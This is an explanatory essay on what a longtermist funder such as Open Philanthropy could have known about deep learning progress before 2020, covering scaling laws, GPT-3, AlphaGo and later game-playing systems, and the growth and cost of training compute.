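# What a funder could have known about deep learning progress before 2020

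## What does the question ask, and by what standard can it be answered?

Longtermist funders are donors and foundations that give large weight to effects on the far future, and so to preventing catastrophes that could end or cripple civilisation. The largest of them, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), began funding work on the risks of artificial intelligence in 2015. Critics now say that it turned to AI too slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, made the sharpest form of this criticism in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* (2025). He wrote that the funder and the effective altruism movement around it had bad timelines, and that these beliefs controlled where the money went. A timeline is a probability forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, meaning AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural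 or industrial revolution.

The charge looks natural in late 2026. On 20 November, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, working with its model Claude, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, as Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*. AI is also speeding up AI research. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays an outside assessment that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

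People who once dismissed the subject have recanted, including Dylan Matthews, who attacked the movement's interest in AI as a journalist in 2015 and now works for Coefficient Giving. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) calls it "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong". The funder has also called itself slow, though about a later period. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) regretted the pace of its spending on technical safety research in 2024, when it spent roughly $50 million, but described its early view of AI as "very prescient". The opposite complaint is that the movement staked too much on AI. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a forum essay from December 2025, presents a coming market crash as an occasion for soul-searching.

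### Deep learning, loss and training compute

Deep learning is a way of building software by adjusting numbers instead of writing rules by hand. The programmer sets up a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic steps arranged in layers, each with adjustable numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers. A training program feeds the network a batch of examples, measures how far its outputs are from the right answers, works out whether raising or lowering each parameter would reduce the error, and changes each one slightly in that direction. It then moves on to the next batch. The standard training run in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) repeated this loop 250,000 times, with about half a million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each batch.

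Their networks were language models. Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is a number for how badly it does so. For a passage of n tokens,

L = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gives the right token a one-in-four chance has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39. At one in two the loss is 0.69. Researchers measure it on text they have held back from training, so that a model gains nothing by memorising its examples. The loss can never reach zero on real text, because no one can predict every word of it.

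Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that the loop uses up. Each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the network makes its prediction, and about four more when the program works out the corrections. For a model with N parameters and D tokens of training text this gives

C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The usual unit for large runs is the petaflop/s-day: a thousand trillion operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations.

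A scaling law is a fitted formula, usually a power law, that describes how loss falls as data, model size or training compute grows. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute removes the same fraction of the remaining reducible loss, and for language models that fraction is small. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook treatment, stresses that multiplying compute by a very large factor reduces loss only modestly.

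### The cutoff, and what 2020 added

Only evidence that existed by 31 December 2019 bears on the charge. Two results from the following five months made many people revise their views, so counting them would make a verdict too easy to reach.

In January 2020 Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, reported that loss fell along smooth power laws in model size, data and compute, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. At a given model size, the network's depth and width hardly affected loss. They saw no sign of the trends bending up to their largest model, which had 1.5 billion parameters, and they advised anyone with more compute to use most of it for a bigger model. Nobody could tell from the curves what a lower loss would be useful for.

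OpenAI supplied much of the answer in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. By the formula above, training took about 3.2 × 10²³ operations, or about 3,600 petaflop/s-days. RoBERTa-Large, a 2019 language model, had taken about 50 petaflop/s-days. The loss stayed close to the power law as compute grew by two more orders of magnitude.

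The larger surprise was that GPT-3 could often do a new task given only an instruction and 10 to 100 examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. This is what "few-shot" means in the paper's title. Earlier systems usually needed further training on thousands of labelled examples for each new task. On LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 86.4%, up from a previous best of 68%. It also got 80.2% of three-digit additions right. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation, since a search of the training text found only 17 of the 2,000 addition problems. When about 80 Americans tried to tell its short news articles from human ones, they were right 52% of the time, barely above chance, compared with 86% for articles from a deliberately bad model.

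It had plain weaknesses as well. GPT-3 trailed specialised systems on several reading and question-answering tests, and it could not spell a word backwards.

The second-largest model in the GPT-3 series, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only half the time and scored under 10% on every harder arithmetic task. Between that model and the largest, loss improved smoothly but arithmetic accuracy jumped. A forecaster who had the entire loss curve in 2019 could therefore have predicted GPT-3's loss and still missed much of what it could do.

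Informed opinion was also still divided in 2020. Brown and colleagues quote researchers who, earlier that year, had seen a gain of only 1.5% on LAMBADA from doubling model size. Those researchers concluded that expanding hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward".

### Three grades of "could have known"

A funder can learn things by reading, by knowing the right people, or by paying someone to find out. These methods demand very different things of a funder, and the more they demand, the weaker the case that a funder was negligent for not knowing.

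Published knowledge is whatever anyone could read by the end of 2019. One example is a 2017 paper by Joel Hestness and colleagues. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) cites it for the finding that the performance of deep learning models often changes predictably with model size, dataset size and compute. That finding is the core of the January 2020 result, and it was published more than two years earlier. To find it, a funder needed only someone who could pick it out from a very large number of machine-learning papers.

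Private knowledge is what insiders would say in confidence. One person who replied to Yudkowsky remembered a confidential talk in 2018 whose hosts either worked closely with Open Philanthropy or advised it on AI. The hosts wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy, because they feared that open discussion would persuade other people that AI was important without persuading them that it was dangerous. This account is one person's memory from seven years earlier and includes no names or predicted arrival dates, so it cannot show how short the timelines were. It does suggest that the largest funder had better access to such opinions than the public did, so it is fair to hold that funder to a stricter standard than a small donor who had read the same material.

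Purchasable knowledge is what a funder could have learned by commissioning research. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown published a measurement of how fast training methods were becoming more efficient. They rebuilt six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019, trained each to the 2012 model's accuracy, and counted the operations required. The 2019 model needed about 44 times fewer than the 2012 model, and the requirement had halved roughly every 16 months. All six designs were public before the cutoff, so a funder could probably have obtained this measurement in 2019 by paying a few engineers.

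Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy relied on this study in a 2020 forecast, after what she called "very little research" on the topic, but assumed slower progress than it found. Looking back at her forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander (2026) puts the efficiency gain she assumed at about 30% a year, against roughly 200% in later data. He treats that error as the main reason her central date, in the 2050s, now looks about twenty years late. The study's halving every 16 months works out to 68% a year, so taking it at face value would have closed some of the gap but left most of it.

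Open Philanthropy later funded research of this kind. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes its support for Epoch AI, a research group founded in 2022 that publishes data on compute and model trends. Companies have little commercial reason to produce such data.

### Three claims inside "too slow"

People who call a funder too slow may mean that its forecast was wrong, that the forecast was unreasonable given the evidence, or that the funder spent its money wrongly. Each claim needs its own test, since one can be true when the others are false.

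One can show that a forecast was wrong by comparing it with what happened, but this is harder when the forecast is a probability. In 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI by 2036 at 10% or more, a figure that Berger and Oehlsen, in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, say "felt very bold at the time". No single outcome could refute it. Forecasts of things one can measure each year, such as the growth of compute, are easier to judge, as are forecasts that the forecaster later revised. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and oversaw its AI work from 2016 to 2022, told Yudkowsky that for several years up to 2021 he had put the chance of transformative AI by 2060 at about 50%, and that he now thinks it more likely than not by around 2031. He granted that this might count as bad timelines, "depending on how foreseeable you thought the update was".

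Foreseeability matters for judging whether the forecast was unreasonable. The test is what a careful person would have concluded from the evidence available at the end of 2019. Later events can help show where to look, but they cannot count as evidence, because people who know an outcome tend to overstate how predictable it was. In 2015, for example, Matthews reasoned that if AI were such a big deal, mainstream computer scientists and insurers would be sounding the alarm, and they were not. His conclusion was wrong, but whether it was foolish to infer it from their silence, two years before the invention of the transformer (the network design behind modern language models), is a separate question.

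Comparison with rival forecasters is a useful but limited standard. Karnofsky said he knew of very few people who had made equally specific and more accurate statements at the time. Yudkowsky told defenders of the 2020 forecast that "I don't know" would have been better than a wrong number. They disagree about whether a funder needs a number to act sensibly.

The claim about spending needs different evidence, which is what grants the funder made and what else it could have funded at the time, because a funder with excellent timelines could still fund poor projects. Karnofsky argued that a chance of 10 to 50% by 2036 was "plenty to motivate urgent action", and said he had spent much effort on what to do if only three, five or ten years remained. If so, the funder's central date matters less than it seems.

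Yudkowsky doubts that a funder's forecasts can be separated so neatly from its spending. He argued that grantees learn what the funder believes and shape their work to match, so a mistaken forecast damages the research even when the budget is generous. But a researcher whose centre had Open Philanthropy funding remembered an Open Philanthropy staff member refusing to state a belief, for fear that grantees would adjust their own views to fit it. Both accounts are recollections that do not establish how common the problem was, and a budget total would not reveal it.

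### Chronology, 2012 to May 2020

The dates of the funder's documents come from Coefficient Giving's *Key Writings on AI Development From Our Staff*, and the sizes of the language models come from Brown and colleagues.

- 2012: AlexNet, a deep neural network, wins the leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin.
- 2015: Open Philanthropy publishes a first, brief report on AI risk and begins work in the area.
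- March 2016: AlphaGo, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind, beats the Go champion Lee Sedol.
- May 2016: Karnofsky publishes the forecast of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.
- June 2017: Researchers at Google introduce the transformer.
- December 2017: Hestness and colleagues publish their paper on predictable scaling.
- May 2018: OpenAI publishes *AI and Compute*, on the growth of the largest training runs.
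- June to October 2018: OpenAI's first GPT model has about 100 million parameters, and Google's BERT about 300 million.
- February 2019: OpenAI announces GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters.
- September to October 2019: Other companies report language models of 8 billion and 11 billion parameters.
- January 2020, after the cutoff: Kaplan and colleagues publish their scaling laws.
- May 2020, after the cutoff: OpenAI publishes the GPT-3 paper.

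## What did AlphaGo and other game-playing systems show?

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. A player typically has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, so there are roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible games, compared with about 10¹²⁴ for chess. Chess programs handled the smaller number by searching millions of positions and scoring each one with rules that people had written. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, combined more than 8,000 factors in its scoring, according to Quanta Magazine. *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts that no scientist managed to write scoring rules that worked for Go.

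AlphaGo, built by Google's DeepMind laboratory, learned from examples how to judge Go positions. Between October 2015 and May 2017 it beat a European champion and then two of the best players in the world. For many people outside the field, these wins were the first public sign that deep learning might be moving faster than they had assumed.

### How AlphaGo worked

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two neural networks that made the search manageable. A policy network reduced the number of moves the program had to consider, and a value network reduced how far ahead it had to look.

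The policy network takes a board position and gives a probability for every legal move. DeepMind first trained it on about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online Go server, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, up from the previous best of 44.4%. DeepMind then made a copy, had it play against earlier versions of itself, and adjusted its parameters to make the moves from won games more likely. The copy beat the original in more than 80% of games. It also won 85% of games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead.

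The value network estimates who will win from a given position. DeepMind first trained it on positions from human games, but successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the network memorised the results and did badly on new games. DeepMind then trained it instead on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the policy network had played against itself, and this overfitting almost disappeared.

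To choose a move, AlphaGo ran many simulated continuations from the current position. At each step of a simulation it took the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through that move, P is the policy network's probability for it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. The search therefore started with moves to which the policy network gave a high probability and shifted towards moves that had good results in the simulations. When the program reached a new position, it averaged the value network's estimate with the result of one very fast, crude game played from there to the end. It used this average to update Q for every move leading to that position. When its time ran out, it played the move it had tried most often.

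### The matches, and what DeepMind removed afterwards

From 5 to 9 October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games. It lost two of five informal games with shorter time limits. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in Seoul while tens of millions of people watched online (Taylor 2016, *The Concept of 'Cat Face'*). A later version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals in January 2017. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

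In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without any human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, also dropped the handcrafted input features and the fast games played to the end, and merged the two networks into one. Training began with random play. In each position the program ran a search, which usually found better moves than the network would have chosen alone. DeepMind then trained the network to match the search's move probabilities, π, and the eventual winner, z, by minimising

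(z − v)² − Σ π ln p,

plus a small penalty on large parameters, where p and v are the network's own move probabilities and its estimate of the result. A better network made the next search stronger, and the stronger search gave the network something better to imitate.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, and after three days it beat that version 100–0. It played on a single machine with four TPUs, Google's neural-network chips, while its opponent used 48. A larger network trained for 40 days beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Playing took less hardware than before, but the training run was among the largest anyone had yet carried out.

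*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero in December. AlphaZero removed what was still specific to Go, such as the use of the board's symmetries, and applied the same method to chess and to shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. It overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, the fully trained version won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none, though it examined 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Against Elmo, the champion shogi program, it won 90 games and lost eight.

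### Was AlphaGo ahead of trend?

On 27 January 2016, the day the news of AlphaGo broke, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that it was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He had earlier said in private that such a jump would be a warning sign. He inferred that human intelligence might be less complicated than people assumed, and that existing algorithms had begun to capture some of its foundations, though he did not think deep learning would necessarily lead to general AI by itself. Other experts were impressed too. One AI researcher, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016), called AlphaGo a more significant advance for machine learning than Deep Blue and thought superhuman play was probably within reach.

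The figure of a decade came from the AlphaGo paper, in which Silver and colleagues wrote that people had believed the feat to be at least a decade away. That is a claim about opinion, not a measured trend. They cited two surveys, from 2000 and 2002, and a 2014 magazine article. Anyone who said "at least a decade" in 2002 was right. The 2014 article is better evidence of surprise, since it drew on Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, one of the strongest Go programs of the time. But Michael Bowling, an expert on game-playing AI, said in 2015 that superhuman Go was at most five years off.

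Measuring the jump requires a scale of playing strength. The usual one is the Elo rating, which turns the difference between two players' ratings into a probability of winning:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(A − B)/400)).

Players with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. A player rated 230 points higher has a 79% chance, and that gap corresponds to about one amateur grade, or "dan", in Go. In DeepMind's tests, the Go program Crazy Stone was rated 1,929, while AlphaGo was rated 2,890 on one machine and 3,140 on the large cluster used against Fan Hui. AlphaGo was therefore roughly four grades stronger than Crazy Stone on one machine and five grades stronger on the cluster.

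Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that Go programs had improved by about one stone a year over three decades, and that around half of the gain came from better hardware. One stone of handicap is worth about one grade. On that trend, AlphaGo was four or five years ahead of its best commercial rival, which was a large jump but well short of ten years.

Even this may overstate it, because the rival programs had stopped improving. Players on a Go forum were already discussing programs of 6-dan strength in March 2012, in the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012). Crazy Stone and its main competitor, Zen, were still 6 dan when DeepMind tested them more than three years later. Had they kept gaining a grade a year, they would have been near 9 dan by the end of 2015. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of Computer Go programs* treats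 9 dan as equal to the highest professional grade. AlphaGo therefore reached professional strength roughly when the trend up to 2012 would have predicted.

In 2011, the Go programmer Hiroshi Yamashita made such an extrapolation and predicted that programs would pass the best humans in four years. That was about one year too early if the Lee Sedol match marks the date, or two if the date is 2017, after the Ke Jie match, as Grace (2020) prefers in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*. Either way, he did much better than those who relied on a general sense of how hard Go was. But this is a single forecast, which people remembered because it came close, and the slowdown after 2012 would probably have led him to a later date if he had repeated the extrapolation in 2014.

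Public signs had also appeared in the year before the Fan Hui match. In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey showed that a network trained on human games could, without using search, beat the traditional search program GNU Go in 86% of games. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, *MIT Technology Review* reported in a headline that month that neural networks looked set to "thrash" the best human players.

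### How much of the jump was hardware?

In early 2016, Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, published the most careful case made at the time against seeing AlphaGo as a sudden breakthrough. He argued that a fair comparison must adjust for hardware, data and effort. AlphaGo's largest version used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors (GPUs), far more than any earlier Go program. Its team had 15 to 20 people, while Facebook's rival program was built by one or two. That program, which combined a neural network with tree search, had climbed two or three grades in a few months. Brundage concluded that observers should lower their estimate of AlphaGo's significance at least slightly.

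DeepMind's own tests give his argument considerable support. With a single GPU, AlphaGo's rating fell to 2,181, only about 250 points above Crazy Stone. Removing the extra hardware therefore eliminated roughly four-fifths of the cluster version's lead over Crazy Stone. The comparison is rough because the two programs used different machines and thinking times.

The same tests also show why hardware was not enough. When DeepMind switched off both networks and left only the search and the fast simulated games, the rating on the same machine dropped to 1,457, well below Crazy Stone. GPUs could improve play only because of the networks. AlphaGo Zero provided more evidence in 2017, when Silver and colleagues trained several network designs on identical data. A newer type of layer added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks added around 600 more.

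Brundage had also said that learning from self-play alone would be more impressive, because nobody could tell how much of AlphaGo's strength came from its database of human games. AlphaGo Zero settled that question within two years by learning from self-play alone. Rival programs were also catching up by then. In July 2017, Zen and another program, CGI, each beat a professional of the highest grade 2–0 without a handicap, according to computer-go.info. Their developers could draw on DeepMind's published methods, so these results cannot show how soon someone else would have reached that level without AlphaGo.

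The hardware explanation was only partly reassuring for a funder. If a rich company could buy several years of progress in Go, it might do the same elsewhere. Brundage recognised this and read AlphaGo as evidence that deep learning improved with more hardware and data. He also noted that adding hardware alone had taken the program from amateur to professional strength, which suggests that the range of human skill is fairly narrow and that a program might cross it quickly.

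### Why games were weak evidence about general ability

A board game gives a learning program three advantages that most useful work does not. The rules specify exactly what follows from each move, so the program can simulate the game perfectly. AlphaZero had the rules from the start and used them in every search. The score is unambiguous, so the program always learns whether it won. The program can also practice as much as its owner can pay for. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, while a person who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish fewer than 200,000.

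None of this holds for running a company or doing original research, where a trial may take months and people may disagree about whether it succeeded. *Is the Fear of Intelligent Machines Justified?*, an essay from March 2016, pointed out that real-world rules are often loose and that surprises keep upsetting plans. Also, nothing AlphaZero learned in one game helped it play another. DeepMind trained separate copies for chess, shogi and Go. Brundage said the field had found general methods for building narrow systems, which was not much progress towards general systems.

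He tested that view with forecasts. Early in 2017 he gave a 70% chance to impressive progress that year in transfer learning, meaning the use of skills from one task in another. After consulting an expert, he marked that forecast as false in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018). He had more success with old Atari video games, where he extended a trend line to predict that the best system's median score would reach 300 to 500% of a professional tester's. It reached 434%, but that system used far more computing power than earlier ones, and the best result with comparable computing power was 223%. Overall, his forecasts did only slightly better than chance.

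The best reply to the sceptics is that one fairly simple method kept working on new games. Chess and shogi suit AlphaGo's type of network less well than Go does, because their pieces move in different ways and can act across the whole board. DeepMind's AlphaZero nonetheless used almost identical settings for all three games. *Learning to Play* calls it the first program to show that a single approach could be both general and strong. Judging by the record in chess before 2017, top performance had seemed to require decades of specialised tuning.

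### OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

Two later systems extended these results to video games with hidden information and no pauses between moves. OpenAI Five played Dota 2, in which two teams of five compete on a map that each team can only partly see. It used no tree search. OpenAI trained it with a standard learning algorithm at great scale, for the equivalent of about 45,000 years of play over ten months. By OpenAI's estimate, this took about 770 petaflop/s-days, roughly a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3 a year later. The system lost to two professional teams in August 2018. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0, and then won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

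OpenAI restricted the game substantially, allowing only 17 of its more than 100 characters and excluding items that let one player control several units at once. The program also received the state of the game as a list of numbers, while its opponents had to read a screen.

DeepMind's AlphaStar played StarCraft II, a war game in which each player builds an economy and an army. In December 2018 it beat two professionals 5–0 each, on a single map and with only one of the game's three factions. It could also see every visible part of the map at once, whereas a human has to move a camera. When DeepMind removed that advantage for a live game in January 2019, one of the two professionals beat it. By October 2019 a new version, with a camera view, tighter limits on its speed and all three factions, ranked above 99.8% of rated human players. DeepMind had first trained it on records of human games,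 then trained each agent for 44 days on 32 TPUs.

In early 2017, Brundage gave a 50% chance that an AI system would beat a StarCraft professional by the end of 2018, so AlphaStar did not greatly surprise people who followed the field. Both systems weakened the claim that deep learning could master only orderly games in which players can see everything. They still needed a simulator, a clear winner and more practice than a person could get in many lifetimes.

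### What a careful outsider concluded in January 2017

Sarah Constantin, a mathematician, reviewed public data on AI performance at the start of 2017 to see how much difference deep learning had made in each field. She found a clear jump above the earlier trend in image and speech recognition, but not in strategy games or language tasks. Chess ratings had risen almost in a straight line for decades, and the best deep-learning chess program, Giraffe, was rated only 2,412, about the level of engines from the late 1990s. For Go, she drew on Brundage's analysis. On several language tests, the leading systems did not use neural networks.

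Constantin also found that exponential growth in hardware had produced roughly linear growth in Elo. She pointed out that linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of winning, because each extra 400 points multiplies those odds by ten. She first claimed that image recognition was slowing down, but corrected this after readers objected that accuracy has to level off as it nears 100%.

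Constantin concluded that the data gave no reason to expect general AI soon from existing methods. She suggested that deep learning might suit images and sound better than concepts and symbols, but labelled this as speculation. Part of her review was out of date within the year, when AlphaZero overtook the best chess programs. Matthew Lai, who had written Giraffe, was one of AlphaZero's creators. Constantin had allowed for this by saying that such engines might improve a great deal with tuning. Her reading of the language results was weaker. Researchers had barely tried large neural networks on some of the tasks, so a flat trend there was limited evidence about what those networks could do. Even so, the review was a reasonable account of the public record, and someone who accepted it would have had no reason for alarm about the next few years.

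### What a funder could fairly have taken from games in 2017

By the end of 2017 a funder had good evidence that a well-resourced laboratory could surpass the best humans at problems with a fast simulator and a clear score within a few years of making a serious attempt. Its systems' progress did not slow when they reached human level. The funder also had reason to distrust predictions based on how hard a task felt, and to check whether any forecast allowed for a large company suddenly taking an interest.

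The evidence on general AI was much weaker. AlphaGo's success was quite likely whether transformative AI was fifteen or fifty years away, so it did little to show which was true. It justified some shift towards earlier dates. Two months after the match in Seoul, Open Philanthropy published a forecast that already allowed for such dates, with at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036.

In 2016, Brundage asked which areas of thought would resist large amounts of computing power, data and expert effort, and whether anyone should be surprised if Google soon announced a fluent language assistant trained on its enormous datasets. Results in games were not enough to answer these questions. A funder would have had to track how fast laboratories were increasing their spending on computation and what results it produced outside games.

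## What did the growth of training compute show?

OpenAI's *AI and compute*, a May 2018 blog post by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, reported that the training compute of the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, rising more than 300,000-fold in total. Over the same period, Moore's law, the long-running trend of computer chip performance doubling every two years, would have produced a sevenfold rise. The post first gave the doubling time as 3.5 months, as AI Impacts' *Trend in compute used in training for headline AI results* records, so early replies use that figure.

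### How OpenAI counted the operations

Few papers reported how many operations a training run had taken, so Amodei and Hernandez worked it out themselves. They counted the operations directly if a paper described the network in enough detail. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their rated speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time.

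AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest, allows both methods. Its creators trained it for five to six days on two graphics processors, each rated at 0.00158 petaflop/s. This gives

2 × 0.00158 × 5.5 × ⅓ ≈ 0.0058 petaflop/s-days.

To count directly, start with the 1.2 million training images, which the program went through 90 times. Each image took about 0.75 billion steps, a step being one multiplication and one addition. Counting the corrections to the parameters as well as the prediction triples the total:

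1.2 million × 90 × 0.75 billion × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ operations.

That is 0.0056 petaflop/s-days. OpenAI gives 0.0054, probably because it did not round the inputs. The two methods agree closely here, though Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be right within a factor of two or three.

An error of that size hardly affects the trend. AlphaGo Zero, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days, used roughly 320,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, which is just over 18 doublings in 61 months. If either estimate were wrong by a factor of three, the doubling time would change by only about ten days.

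The choice of systems matters much more. Amodei and Hernandez charted well-known results that had used a lot of compute for their time, and they separately listed some breakthroughs that had used less. The chart therefore left out the transformer, the network design that later made GPT-3 possible. The transformer took 0.089 petaflop/s-days in June 2017, about one twenty-thousandth of AlphaGo Zero's total.

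### What Amodei and Hernandez concluded

The growth came partly from better chips, but mostly from researchers who found ways to use more chips at once and were willing to pay for them. Most of the results on the chart from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight graphics processors.

Amodei and Hernandez thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon. They believed the hardware for the largest runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars. Companies already owned far more chips for running finished models than for training new ones, and the world was spending about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. They also wrote that past trends were not enough to predict how long the growth would last or what would happen while it continued.

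"AI and Compute" reported that more compute seemed to improve performance predictably in many existing areas, but sometimes only exposed the weaknesses of current algorithms. It did not estimate how much better a system would become with ten times the compute, or give a date for human-level AI. It concluded that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and misuse immediately.

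Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, was a little bolder when he spoke to the US Congress in June 2018 (*Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*). He said OpenAI expected the trend to continue, with substantial increases each year for at least five years. He did not know whether this would be enough for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he meant systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

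Open Philanthropy had a direct link to this research. Hernandez had helped its staff make forecasts, and he began to think about forecasting AI progress while working with it, as he recounts in 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* (2020). In the same interview he called his result "a modest update towards more progress" and said that even this was not obvious. He thought that how much someone should update depended on their earlier beliefs and on how impressive they found current systems.

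### How long could anyone afford it?

In *Interpreting AI compute trends*, published two months after OpenAI's post, Ryan Carey (2018) calculated when the growth in training compute would become too expensive to continue. He first estimated that the whole AlphaGo Zero experiment had cost about $10 million, based on DeepMind's hardware spending and the public price of Google's chips.

Training compute was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of computation was falling tenfold every 4 to 12 years. From these rates, Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. His formula mistakenly uses the number of years per tenfold rise in compute instead of the number of tenfold rises per year. The correct range is about 1.05 to 1.3 years, which would make his dates three to six months earlier.

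Carey then set two limits on spending. Amazon and Google each spent around $20 billion a year on research and development, so he took that as the most a company could put into one experiment. For a government he used $200 billion, or 1% of US economic output, roughly the share that went to the Manhattan Project at its peak. Costs starting at $10 million would reach the company limit in about 3.5 to 4.5 years and the government limit in five to six. If specialised chips made computation a thousand times cheaper than expected, the trend could last another three to four years. He therefore expected it to end within 3.5 to 10 years unless the economy began to grow at an extraordinary rate, and he stressed that it could end sooner.

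He also asked what the trend would reach before it ended. One natural yardstick is the computation needed to simulate a human brain through eighteen years of childhood. The median published estimate for simulating a brain was 10¹⁸ operations a second, or 1,000 petaflop/s. Over eighteen years this comes to

1,000 × 18 × 365 ≈ 7 million petaflop/s-days.

Current AI systems learn more slowly than people, so Carey also considered the compute needed to simulate a brain for longer than a human childhood. AlphaGo Zero became superhuman at Go after about 2.5 million games, which would take a person nearly 300 years at an hour per game. Carey's most demanding milestone was simulating the entire evolution of nervous systems.

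| What the run would simulate | Petaflop/s-days | When the trend would get there |
|---|---|---|
| A brain for 18 years, lowest estimate | 200 | Already passed |
| A brain for 18 years, median estimate | 7 million | Within 3.5 years |
| A brain for about 300 years, median estimate | About 100 million | About 14 months after that |
| A brain for 18 years, highest estimate | 70 trillion | Not before the money ran out |
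| The evolution of nervous systems | At least 3 × 10²¹ | Not for many decades |

Carey guessed that AGI would need less compute than the evolution figure, but he could not tell whether it would need more or less than the 300-year figure. Humans write most of the algorithm, so a computer does not have to rediscover it through evolution. But general intelligence probably takes more examples to learn than Go does.

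The milestones gave a funder reason to take early dates seriously, but little help in choosing among them. Estimates of the computation for the same eighteen years of brain activity differ by a factor of more than 300 billion. AlphaGo Zero's training had already exceeded the lowest estimate, yet its abilities were nothing like an eighteen-year-old's. Carey acknowledged that a detailed simulation might use far more computation than the brain's thinking requires, and that having enough computation would not provide an algorithm as good as the brain's.

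### Garfinkel's opposite reading

In *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, a post he revised in February 2019, Ben Garfinkel argued that the same figures could count against expectations of rapid progress. If people had underestimated how fast compute was growing, they had overestimated how much progress each increase had produced. They had also overestimated how long the growth could last, as Carey's arithmetic showed.

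Suppose that compute was the only cause of progress, and that each tenfold increase in compute produced the same amount of progress. An observer who assumed that training compute had followed Moore's law since 2012 would have estimated a sevenfold rise, or 0.85 of a tenfold step. The real rise was 300,000-fold, or about 5.5 steps. The observer had already seen the progress, so they would learn from the true figure that each step had produced less than a sixth as much as they had thought. If the fast growth continues, the smaller gain per step and the faster growth cancel out, and the observer's forecast of progress stays the same. If growth falls back to Moore's law, progress slows to less than a sixth of its earlier pace.

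Garfinkel thought this pessimistic reading should be the default, because that is how people treat other fields. Drug companies spend more every year and have much better technology than they once had, yet new drugs arrive no faster, and people don't take the rising budgets as a sign that many more cures are coming soon.

Garfinkel allowed for one important exception. If a system needs some fixed amount of compute to match a person, and the estimate of that amount rests on evidence about brains rather than recent AI progress, then faster growth in compute would bring forward the date when AI matches people. But the estimate would have to be sound, the growth would have to last long enough, and that much compute would have to be nearly sufficient to match a person. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three parts convincing. Even if someone did, he thought the OpenAI figures would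 mainly shorten the wait from ten years to five for people who already expected compute to reach the required amount.

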